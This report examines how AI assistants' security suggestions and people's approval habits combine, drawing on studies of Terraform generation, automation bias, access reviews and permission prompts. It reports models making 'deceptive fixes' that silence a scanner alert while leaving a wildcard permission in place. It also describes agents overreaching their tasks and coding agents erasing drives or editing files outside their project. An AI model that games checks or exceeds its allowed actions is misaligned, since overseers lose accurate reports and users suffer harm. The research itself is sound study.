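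A request can also leave out the part that matters. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, tested this in May 2026 with 17 requests for storage, encryption keys and networks on Amazon's cloud. They wrote each request at three levels of detail. The first didn't mention security, the second added general advice such as encrypting data and blocking public access, and the third listed the exact checks that the file had to pass. Two security scanners, Checkov and Trivy, then examined the files that were valid Terraform. These are the numbers of files with no medium or worse problem according to Trivy, the more lenient scanner:

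| Model | Security not mentioned | General advice | Exact checks listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (134 files) | 4 | 102 | 124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (106 files) | 5 | 78 | 84 |
| GPT-5.4 (about 145 files) | 2 | 51 | 24 |

Newer models have since replaced all three, but the jump between the first two columns is too large to ignore. The models could write safer configurations but mostly didn't until asked. GPT-5.4 did worse when given the full list, which Vargas and colleagues attribute to elaborate encrypted designs whose parts depended on one another in ways Trivy couldn't resolve. An administrator who asks for "a bucket for invoices" will probably get a working bucket, but she may need to know what to ask for to get a secure one.

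An administrator can learn little about how secure suggested code is from whether it is valid. GPT-5.4 produced valid Terraform most often, 85.3 per cent of the time, but had the worst security record of the three models. WizardCoder, a much smaller open model, produced valid code 77.8 per cent of the time, but none of its files passed Checkov.

Checkov is strict, though, and fails a file that breaks any of its rules. Even with the exact checks listed, only 31 of Claude Opus 4's 134 files passed, and only 2 files passed from each of the other two large models. The most common failures were storage without event notifications and storage without a copy in a second region, and many organisations deliberately do without both. A failed scan is therefore weaker evidence of a misconfiguration than the percentages suggest.

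### Fixes that satisfy the scanner

Assistants also suggest edits to clear alerts, such as a scanner's report of a problem in a file. Because the scanner looks for a pattern, the model's edit can remove that pattern without removing the risk.

*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested for this kind of error in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from 2025. All three are far behind current models, so the study can show that the error exists but not how common it is today. Each model attempted the same repairs, and 96 per model went through the full evaluation. Of these, 68 were repairs to real Terraform files from public repositories, and 28 were repairs to files in which the researchers had planted a single fault.

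Gemini's repairs cleared the targeted alert in 80 of the 96 cases (83.3 per cent), but only 10 files (10.4 per cent) ended up free of all alerts. The prompt limited each repair to one finding and ruled out changes to unrelated resources, so a repair that removed one of a file's six alerts followed the instructions. The 10.4 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often the repairs failed, but it does show that resolving one alert doesn't necessarily make a file secure.

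The better evidence comes from people who read the repairs in the 37 cases where Terraform could calculate the effect of the change. All 23 repairs of planted faults were sound. Of the 14 repairs to real files, three were sound, one failed to clear its alert, and 10 cleared the alert but left the underlying problem. GPT-4o cleared the alert without fixing the problem in nine of the 14 cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in eight. Alsaid and colleagues call such repairs "deceptive fixes", although they found no evidence that a model meant to deceive anyone.

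In one paper's main example, a permission policy on Amazon's cloud has an asterisk in place of a resource name, which grants access to every resource. A scanner flags the asterisk, and the model splits the policy into two statements. The first names a particular resource, and the second keeps the asterisk in a position that the scanner doesn't flag. The alert disappears and the edit appears to tighten the policy, but the account can still do everything it could do before, because Amazon's cloud combines the permissions from both statements.

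Alsaid and colleagues attribute nine of Gemini's 10 bad fixes to one check, CKV2_AWS_11, which they describe as a test for wildcards in permission policies. But Checkov's own index lists CKV2_AWS_11 as a check that private networks log their traffic, and Vargas and colleagues describe it the same way. *TerraProbe* may give the wrong identifier for a real wildcard check. Otherwise, its account of nine of the 10 cases can't be right. Until this is resolved, the surviving wildcard example is best taken as an illustration of how such a fix would work.

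The figure of 10 out of 14 may also be too high. Most of the real files had failed Terraform's planning step because supporting files were missing. When the researchers supplied these, they could judge another 31 repairs, none of which was a deceptive fix. If these were new cases, as seems likely from the totals, the rate for real files falls from 71 per cent to 22 per cent (10 out of 45).

An older result supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on that check. Alsaid and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Low and colleagues in which GPT-4 cleared 84.7 per cent of a scanner's alarms, but about a fifth of the apparent fixes either produced invalid files or didn't address the actual misconfiguration. Across the two studies, both of which used old models, very roughly one in five apparent fixes failed to solve the problem. Newer models may well do better, particularly if the prompt explains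 what the check is for. The *TerraProbe* prompt gave only the check's name and location, and an engineer who had never seen the check might have made the same edit.

### How people compare

An organisation that stops using an assistant relies on configurations written by its own staff, which also have plenty of faults. Vo and colleagues, cited by Alsaid and colleagues, found administrator rights granted by default in 84.5 per cent of the Terraform repositories they surveyed.

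In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) ran the same scanners over AI-generated and human-written files. He gave 100 deployment tasks to 12 model configurations and collected 1,196 files. The configurations were Claude Opus 4.6 in three reasoning modes, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 in two modes, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three small open models. The human-written files were 634 templates from public repositories. He then counted scanner findings per resource, such as a server or a storage bucket. Long files tend to have fewer findings per resource, so he compared files of similar length.

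Every configuration did worse than the human templates, with 3.21 to 3.87 times as many findings per resource. Models from six companies were all within that narrow range, which suggests that switching models wouldn't have helped much. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 reason before answering cut its findings on simple tasks by about 13 per cent, but telling it to think step by step made no measurable difference.

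The comparison is not entirely fair to the models, however, because 52 of the 100 tasks asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open port for remote logins. A model that followed those instructions had a finding counted against it. Shaw's first version mistakenly described the tasks as neutral, and an outside researcher, Lokesh Chauhan, spotted the error in the published data. Without the insecure requests, the models' rate was still 2.4 to 3.9 times the human rate by Shaw's classification of the tasks, and 2.5 to 4.2 times by Chauhan's.

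The templates Shaw used were also written for different tasks. Many are polished examples that their authors chose to publish, and administrators may do worse in routine work. The scanners also count departures from recommended practice, most of which an attacker couldn't exploit.

Shaw also notes that his software undercounted resources in two of the four file formats, which inflates the models' findings per resource there. In Terraform, the format he trusts most, the models averaged 4.60 findings per resource against 2.75 for people, a ratio of only 1.7. The models' Terraform files were about ten times as long, however, and accounting for length would raise that ratio. The models very probably did write less secure configurations than the people who wrote the public templates, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as "three and a half times".

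The gap was widest, at 4.9 times, for files with a single resource. It shrank to 1.4 times for files with 20 or more, where it could have been due to chance. Some of the excess in the smallest files may come from the undercounting. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for suggest-only assistants, which mostly propose small changes, such as one exemption, one role or one more group in an existing policy.

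## Why administrators accept wrong suggestions

An overly broad exemption takes effect only when someone approves it. Administrators often approve one for reasons other than carelessness or blind trust. They may be busy with something else, or checking may seem to take more time than it is worth. Approval is also easier when the suggestion is well explained, the assistant has a good record, the deadline is short, or the administrator believes someone else will catch mistakes.

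Nearly all the evidence on these causes comes from outside IT administration. Most participants in the studies were doctors, students or members of the public doing paid tasks online. A trial in which security analysts sorted suspected phishing emails is closer to an administrator's work, but how strongly each cause affects administrators is still largely a guess.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes "weak automation bias", in which people don't look at contrary evidence that is readily available, from "strong automation bias", in which they know about the evidence and follow the advice anyway. Distraction can explain why an administrator didn't open the list of eight accounts, but not why she ignored a problem she saw there.

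### Distraction and the cost of checking

Suppose the suggestion about the eight accounts arrives while the administrator is on a call about a failed network connection. She reads the description, sees nothing alarming and approves it. Complacency is typically associated with competing tasks, but people also over-rely on automation when they have only one task. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, cites earlier work suggesting that total mental load matters more than the number of tasks.

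People sometimes keep checking an automated system even when they are busy. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, Sato and colleagues had 40 people track a target while monitoring a system whose alerts were right 70 per cent of the time. Participants in the high-risk condition trusted the alerts more, especially under heavy load, but still monitored the system effectively.

Advice can also direct attention within a task. In five experiments with 1,435 people, included in the same review, Matzen and colleagues found that users had more trouble noticing targets the AI had missed than spotting its false alarms. When an administrator compares the old and new versions of a policy, the highlighting marks the agent's proposed changes but not an account that the agent should have included.

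Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, estimates that safety engineers reviewing an AI's draft spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort verifying what it found and the rest looking for what it missed. These figures are assumptions in a mathematical model, not measurements. The reasoning behind them is plausible, because reviewers know when they have checked every item on a list but can't be sure that nothing is missing from it.

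Even an administrator with nothing else to do may skip a check because of its cost. An assistant can draft a policy in seconds, but suppose that checking it in the logs and with colleagues takes her 40 minutes, and that one suggestion in 25 is wrong. Even if she never misses an error, each one she finds costs her:

25 × 40 minutes = 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours

If one suggestion in five were wrong, finding a wrong one would take an administrator, on average, 3 hours and 20 minutes of checking. Skipping the check may be sensible if the worst outcome is an unnecessary MFA prompt, but not if a mistake could lock out the company. She may have to do much of the check to find out which case applies.

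People do seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In one experiment covered by Romeo and Conti, Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with AI help and found that explanations could reduce over-reliance if they made checking worth the effort. In another, by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people selected job candidates from an AI dashboard. They checked less when the dashboard gave each candidate a single matching score than when it gave separate scores for education, skills and personality, although their decisions were no worse. Across the experiment, people who checked more thoroughly decided more accurately. A label such as "low impact" could likewise lead an administrator to check less, because it gives her an answer before she has looked at any accounts.

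Programmers can put off some of their checking of AI suggestions. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study in which users of Copilot, an AI coding assistant, spent 22.4 per cent of their time thinking about and verifying suggestions, and kept verifying them after accepting them. Checking later is fine for code that nobody is using yet, but if an administrator accepts an edit to a live policy before checking it, any mistake can affect her colleagues before she finds it.

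People may be less likely to check an AI tool's output when they expect the tool to save them time. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly used an AI tool for reviewing research, and 22 of them said afterward that they would accept its summaries without checking them. People who expected to save more time were somewhat more willing to skip the check (a correlation of 0.30). *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found in three experiments with 2,691 people that users overestimated how much time and effort AI saved them on simple tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking. An administrator might therefore skip a check to preserve a time saving that is smaller than she thinks.

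### Explanations that persuade

A written explanation ought to make checking cheaper. It can instead make a suggestion more convincing without making its errors any easier to see.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with high-school graduates, 25 in each group. Each participant judged eight AI answers to difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and few participants could solve the problems themselves. They earned a bonus for each correct judgement. These are the results for three of the five groups:

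| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues describe one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative. In their study, however, the argument in favour slightly improved participants' overall accuracy, because it raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by about four. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of four or seven points could easily be due to chance.

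One model answered the questions and another wrote the one-sided arguments, so the arguments couldn't describe how the first model had reached its answers. In 83 per cent of cases, participants still rated the arguments helpful for understanding how it had done so, compared with only 56.5 per cent for the first model's actual reasoning text. An administrator's sense that she understands why the agent chose these eight accounts is therefore poor evidence that she does.

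A larger experiment gives firmer evidence about acceptance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge 20 cases each, such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and three-quarters also saw its written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often, and had no measurable effect on accuracy. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right, but administrators often don't get that feedback.

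Explanations can help a great deal in other tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. They got 72.5 per cent right when a language model explained its answer and 48.5 per cent when it gave only the answer. With explanations, they also recovered from more of the model's errors, but still fewer than half.

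The difference probably arises because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test an explanation, while a Conditional Access suggestion doesn't. If the agent writes, "This change extends MFA to eight unprotected users, in line with your existing policy," the statement is true but doesn't help the administrator notice the printers. If it instead wrote, "Two of these accounts sign in every five minutes from a single address in the warehouse," she could work out the problem herself.

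Experienced people also take shortcuts when judging fluent text. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which users treated a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. They also describe experienced developers who treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. An administrator takes a similar shortcut by approving a policy based on the agent's description without reading the policy itself.

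### A good record

An administrator who has approved 24 good suggestions has some reason to trust the next one. But the first 24 may have been easier, and the assistant's suggestions could get worse just as she stops checking them. Its first scans are likely to find plain oversights, such as new employees whom nobody added to a policy. Once she has fixed those, a larger share of the accounts without MFA will lack it for a reason, such as those used by printers.

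First impressions affect reliance. Romeo and Conti review an experiment in which Nourani and colleagues showed 116 people either an AI system's strengths or its weaknesses first. People who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Experts revised their trust over time more than novices did, but the order in which they saw the system's errors still affected them.

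An administrator may also remember the assistant as more accurate than it was, because people notice lockouts much sooner than excessive permissions. If she approves 100 suggestions, of which 96 are right, three grant too much access and one causes a lockout, she may think 99 were right.

People can also trust a tool for reasons other than their experience with it. Duan and colleagues, as reported in Romeo and Conti's review, found that people carry trust over from one AI system to the next, which they don't usually do with human colleagues. An administrator who has had a good year with a coding assistant may therefore start out trusting the one that edits access policies. Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey also found that people responded differently to a decision aid depending on whether the experimenters had described it as highly competent.

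### Time pressure

In the best recent test of time pressure, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task after a two-week break, when they could see an AI's estimates. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but it also led them to abandon a correct assessment for a wrong one at a rate of about 7 per cent. Time pressure didn't raise that rate, but it made the experts rely more on the AI and made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

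An administrator usually has to approve or reject a suggested change, whereas a pathologist can move an estimate part of the way towards a suggested one. For the administrator, the nearest equivalent to a larger error might be a change that applies more widely. For example, if she has five minutes before a meeting, she might approve a new rule for everyone that she might have limited to one department if she'd had an hour to spare.

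Other experiments on time pressure have had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied on automation more when time was short, and another in which they relied on it less. Romeo and Conti review an experiment with 40 people in which the AI's suggestion had more influence when people had less time to decide after seeing it, but they resisted it better in a spatial reasoning task than when estimating numbers.

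Assistants may also create time pressure. Siddique argues that managers who see an AI produce a draft in minutes will allow less time for the whole job, including the review. If a company buys an assistant to halve the time its administrators spend on access policies, and then fills the saved time with other work, careful checking will make them look slow.

An administrator who lacks the time or knowledge to judge a suggestion can snooze it while she looks into it, but AI advice may make her less likely to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice become less willing to admit that they don't know, even if the advice is wrong. People withheld judgement more often when money was at stake, whether or not they had AI advice.

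### Someone else's responsibility

An administrator may approve a change without looking closely because a manager still has to approve the ServiceNow ticket. The manager approves the ticket because an administrator has presumably looked at the change. Both may assume that the 10 per cent rule would pause a bad rollout, but that rule doesn't apply to edits to a live policy. The change may therefore go through without either of them opening the list of accounts.

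There is little evidence that reminding people they are responsible reduces over-reliance. In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues on choosing job candidates, emphasising responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly people checked, while telling them about possible errors in the system made them check more. Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy, but Bengio and colleagues list it among the factors that affect the size of automation bias, so the matter isn't settled. An experiment on individual choices also can't show what happens when several approvers rely on one another, and this reliance has the weakest evidence of all the causes.

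Formal responsibility may also conflict with an administrator's other goals. Mitchell and colleagues note that the person overseeing an AI agent is often also its user, with a job to finish. An administrator who wants to close an MFA gap before an audit is also supposed to look for reasons to reject the change. Having to handle many such requests hurts both goals and can lead to approval fatigue.

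### Why a proposal may be riskier than information

If the agent only listed the eight accounts, with each one's owner, device and last sign-in, the administrator would have to decide what to do about each account and would probably notice that two were for printers. When the agent instead proposes adding all eight to the policy, she only has to decide whether to object.

Researchers divide automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. NASA training slides simplify these to two questions, "what's going on" and "what do we do?" A suggest-only assistant answers both, unlike a list of unprotected accounts, which answers only the first.

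Automation that does more of the work tends to improve results while it functions and to leave people worse off when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend this pattern, which they had found in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The name "lumberjack effect" comes from the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. The meta-analysis ranked the versions of automation in each experiment by how much they did, and compared that ranking with people's performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that performance always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell:

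| Experiments | Performance while automation worked | Performance after it failed |
|---|---|---|
| All that measured the outcome | 0.51 | −0.34 |
| Those that compared help with information to help with choosing an action | 0.68 | −0.90 |

The pattern was much stronger in experiments where the automation moved from informing people to choosing for them. This is probably because people have to understand a situation to choose an action, and that understanding helps them when the automation fails.

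That is a plausible argument for giving administrators information instead of proposals, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the −0.90 alone. Only six experiments compared the two kinds of help, and apparently just two of them measured performance after a failure. Failure also meant a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the task by hand. An administrator who gets a wrong suggestion has no such signal that anything has failed.

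The finding may not hold for experts in complicated jobs either. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test in which expert operators did realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator, and the trade-off didn't appear. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment wasn't a proper test of the effect. In a separate exchange with another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a complex system, because these systems are too unpredictable.

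Like the operators' job, an administrator's is complex and takes expertise. But she may spend only a minute on a suggestion, which is more like a laboratory task. Proposals probably make it easier to overlook the printers, but nobody knows by how much. A company that switched from proposals to lists would also lose the drafting that made the assistant worth buying.

### Where the evidence disagrees

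Measured over-reliance varies widely, even among professionals. Romeo and Conti review an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists AI-generated scores for mammograms. When the AI's score was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced. These drops are far larger than the pathologists' 7 per cent, which counts only correct assessments that the experts had first made alone and then abandoned.

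Expertise helps in most of these studies, but it is not a reliable safeguard. When the AI mislabelled a tutoring decision in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors were also wrong 66 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for members of the public. Some participants would have been wrong without the AI, but people who saw no AI labels made significantly fewer of these errors.

For an administrator, the useful expertise may be knowledge of the local environment. A newly hired specialist could know every Conditional Access setting and still approve the change to the printers, while a less skilled colleague who had installed those printers would object at once.

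Participants in three studies reviewed by Romeo and Conti showed no general tendency to follow AI advice. They, including 124 police officers in one study and 114 people making mental health diagnoses in another, mostly accepted advice that matched what they already believed. If administrators have the same confirmation bias, their errors would depend on their existing beliefs. An administrator who already thinks the company is too lax would accept extra restrictions with little scrutiny but examine every exemption, and would be more likely to cause lockouts than over-permissions.

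Romeo and Conti answer that these studies don't explain why people sometimes follow wrong advice from a system they say they dislike. In one experiment, radiologists rated AI advice as lower in quality than other physicians did, but still relied on it. This is a fair point, but the review can't show how common automation bias is, because it included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, and researchers tend to look for a problem where they expect to find it.

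Some professionals also distrust good advice. Romeo and Conti note that experts can reject AI recommendations because they trust their own routines, and that an early bad experience can cause lasting distrust.

### How many wrong changes go live

Simple arithmetic shows how an assistant's accuracy and an administrator's scrutiny combine:

wrong changes going live = suggestions × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones accepted

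In a hypothetical company that replaces a weak assistant with a better one, administrators check the new assistant's suggestions less carefully because they have less reason to doubt them.

| | Weak assistant | Better assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong suggestions | 200 (20%) | 40 (4%) |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 60 (30% of 200) | 24 (60% of 40) |
| Wrong changes as a share of all suggestions | 6% | 2.4% |

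The company is better off with the second assistant, because 24 wrong changes go live instead of 60. Yet over-reliance has doubled, from 30 to 60 per cent, so each wrong suggestion is twice as likely to get through. In this example, even if the administrators stopped checking altogether, only 40 wrong changes would go live. A high rate of over-reliance therefore doesn't prove that an assistant does more harm than a less trusted one.

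The improvement could still disappear in two ways. The company might let the better assistant make 2,500 suggestions instead of 1,000, which would bring the number of wrong changes back to 60. Or the 24 remaining errors might each do two and a half times as much damage on average, and so as much harm in total as the original 60. This could well happen, because a better assistant would probably eliminate the obvious mistakes first and leave those that depend on facts it can't see, such as which account the company needs in an emergency.

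The formula also leaves out correct suggestions that administrators reject and problems that the assistant never mentions. If administrators reject a tenth of the better assistant's 960 correct suggestions, 96 gaps stay open. That is four times the number of wrong changes, although most of those gaps may matter less than a lockout.

In the research, people followed wrong advice in 7 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the task and the measure, so a company can't take the last number in the formula from those results. With 40 wrong suggestions, that range would mean about 3 to 30 wrong changes.

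## What happens when there are many requests to approve

The share of wrong suggestions that an administrator accepts may rise with the number of requests she handles. If she gets one difficult suggestion a month, she can set aside an afternoon for it. If she gets 60 a day and nearly all are routine, she learns that approving them has no bad consequences, and she may stop reading them. Psychologists use the term habituation for this kind of weakening response to repetition. A long queue makes the problem worse, because her manager can see how many requests are still open but not how many she judged correctly.

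Some requests also leave out information the administrator needs to judge them. Sending her fewer requests may reduce habituation, but it won't help her judge a request that contains only a name and a button.

Most measurements of approval fatigue come from programmers and members of the public supervising AI agents, but identity administrators have long had a similar problem in access reviews.

### Access reviews

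An access review is a periodic check that people still need the access they have. The reviewer is often a manager or group owner and may know little about the systems involved.

Microsoft's *Review access to groups and applications in access reviews* describes how a reviewer in Entra opens a list of people and selects "Approve", "Deny" or "Don't know" for each. If she selects "Don't know", the person keeps their access and Entra logs her answer. Someone she denies usually keeps their access until the review period ends.

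Suppose a finance manager has to review 200 people and knows 30 of them. At two minutes each, the review would take six hours and 40 minutes. Wrong approvals are also less likely than wrong denials to bring complaints. Microsoft acknowledges in its training material that reviewers often lack the time, and sometimes the data, to decide.

She can finish much faster by clicking "Accept recommendations" without selecting anyone, and then "Submit". That applies Entra's recommendation to everyone she hasn't yet reviewed. Depending on how the administrator set up the review, Entra recommends denying people who have been inactive for at least 30 days, or people whose access differs from that of their peers.

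The button can therefore remove some stale access with almost no effort, rather than approving everyone. But like other tools that use past activity to estimate need, the inactivity test could remove access from someone who still needs it, such as an auditor who uses the finance files once a quarter.

The peer comparison might catch someone who still signs in every day but has moved to another department. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Entra ID Access Reviews Get Machine Learning Recommendations* (2023) explains that the comparison measures how close people are in the organisation's reporting structure, so it depends on the directory listing the right managers. The comparison could also flag a lawyer who works on an engineering group's contracts and belongs in that group. Microsoft was promoting these recommendations in 2023 as a way to reduce "attestation fatigue".

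### Microsoft's Access Review Agent

In September 2025 Microsoft announced an AI Access Review Agent, using the example of a fictional finance manager who dreads access reviews. The agent gathered evidence about each person, recommended approval or denial, and discussed its recommendations with the reviewer in a Teams chat, but the reviewer made the final decision.

According to Microsoft, a fixed scoring method produced each recommendation, and a language model then wrote a justification from the same evidence. The agent supported only reviews with up to 35 decisions, so it couldn't help with the longest lists, where fatigue is probably worst.

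In Practical 365's *Agents Should Use All Available Data*, the Microsoft specialist Tony Redmond agreed that reviewers often click through a list just to finish it, but doubted that a Teams chat would change that. His main criticism was that the agent used no more information than a manual review. Microsoft's last description of the agent only partly bears him out:

| Evidence | Standard recommendations | Access Review Agent |
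|---|---|---|
| Recent sign-ins | Yes | Yes |
| Closeness to other members in the reporting structure | Yes | Yes |
| Disabled account or end of employment | No | Yes |
| Job change processed in the past 30 days | No | Yes |
| Earlier review decisions | No | Yes |
| Earlier access requests (for some reviews) | No | Yes |
| Sensitivity of the group's information | No | No |
| Whether the group's settings block guests | No | No |
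| Files edited or messages posted in the group | No | No |

Either Microsoft added evidence after Redmond wrote, or he overstated his point. He was right about the last three rows, which contain evidence he wanted the agent to use. Without that evidence, the agent could tell the finance manager that someone had signed in, but not whether that person had accessed the finance files.

Using earlier decisions could also preserve old mistakes. If last year's reviewer approved all 30 members of a group without checking them, the agent used those approvals as evidence this year. Microsoft doesn't say how much weight the agent gave them.

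Microsoft has since gone further than Redmond asked, announcing that the agent would never leave preview and that the company would remove it on 27 March 2026. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* records that the agent's manual disappeared on 1 April. Microsoft cited customer feedback but didn't say what customers disliked. Cost may have been one reason. A review with 20 decisions used about 4.5 of Microsoft's computing units. At the $4 per unit that Redmond quotes, that is about $18, or 90 cents per decision.

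Microsoft said it would use what it had learned to improve ordinary access reviews. Petri's *Microsoft Entra Tightens Identity Governance As AI and Shadow IT Risks Grow* reports that the company has since released "user-centric" reviews, which presumably let a reviewer consider all of one person's access together. Other companies are still pursuing the original idea. SC Media's *Identity at machine speed* reports that Okta, a competitor, is marketing AI recommendations for access requests as a cure for "blind rubber-stamping".

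### Permission prompts in a simulated day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people catch an AI agent that exceeds its task. In August 2026, 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for tasks the user had assigned, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

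One group had to allow or deny every action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI model referred to them. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, and then saw prompts for the kinds they had set to "ask".

| Group | People | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
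| Approves every action | 34 | 18 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| AI model screens actions first | 44 | 10 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| Sets rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

People in the first group allowed about 94 per cent of the necessary actions but only 40 per cent of the overreaching ones, so they weren't approving everything blindly. The 40 per cent includes calling the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. Many people would consider that call helpful even though nobody had asked for it. Without it, the group approved 66 of 204 overreaching actions, or 32 per cent.

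The groups with fewer prompts approved more overreaching actions, so the number of prompts was probably not the main problem. The third group's result is hard to interpret because it includes only actions that people had chosen to decide case by case. Yan also assigned some late recruits directly to that group instead of at random, although the group still blocked the least overreach when Yan excluded them.

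Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and so put off most of the decisions. They later approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions that they had said an assistant should never take. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, but probably not all of them did.

The study provides little evidence about fatigue itself, since the whole session took about 11 minutes. People in the first group spent about eight seconds on each prompt, and their choices had no real consequences. They were also not identity administrators, who have more expertise and more to lose. But the participants' task was easier in one respect, because each prompt described the action in plain language and they could compare it with the assigned task. An administrator often needs facts that aren't on her screen.

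Here too, postponing a decision probably doesn't ensure that anyone will make it carefully. An organisation that requires approval for every suggestion has in effect chosen "ask" for everything. It could settle some cases in advance, for instance by barring any suggested change to the break-glass accounts.

### Prompts that people switch off or can't interpret

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about coding agents that misused access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as an erased drive, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any harm.

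Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Six cases involved both problems.

In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched for the result. The code changed one word in a file outside the project folder. The user could also choose not to be asked again about that type of edit.

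Short prompts can be just as uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what is in the script. Similarly, an administrator asked to "add Finance-External to the exemption" can easily read the request but can't tell from it who belongs to that group.

These reports can't show how often review fails, because people rarely post about a prompt that saved their files. The counts are also approximate. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

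Many programmers seem to avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start with the prompts switched off. At some point, 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Microsoft doesn't let administrators switch off approval for the Conditional Access agent's edits to existing policies. But an access reviewer can come close to skipping approval by choosing "Accept recommendations", which applies the recommendations to every remaining name at once.

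### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic says Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Its earlier figure, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93 per cent. Anthropic takes the newer figure as a sign that many users click reflexively, but also says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

That second point matters a great deal. Suppose two people each review 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous:

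| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe requests approved | 970 of 970 | 943 of 970 |
| Dangerous requests approved | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Overall approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Both have the same approval rate, although one stopped every dangerous request and the other stopped only three. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent also does not prove that users became less careful. The agent may have improved or started asking about safer commands.

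An AI reviewer can have an even higher approval rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Codex that approves about 99 per cent of the actions referred to it. The reviewer may be too lenient, but fatigue can't explain its approval rate.

To distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a practice environment and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the command. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

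This is the most direct evidence here that people check requests less carefully after seeing many of them. But the testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on. If that rate had held throughout, the overall share missed would have been about 83 per cent instead of 86.4, so most of the failures had some other cause. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and they may not have understood the commands or may have assumed that the practice environment was safe.

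Differences between testers may also explain part of the decline. Those who got through 50 prompts before seeing the dangerous one may have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, which it used to promote an automated replacement for most manual approvals.

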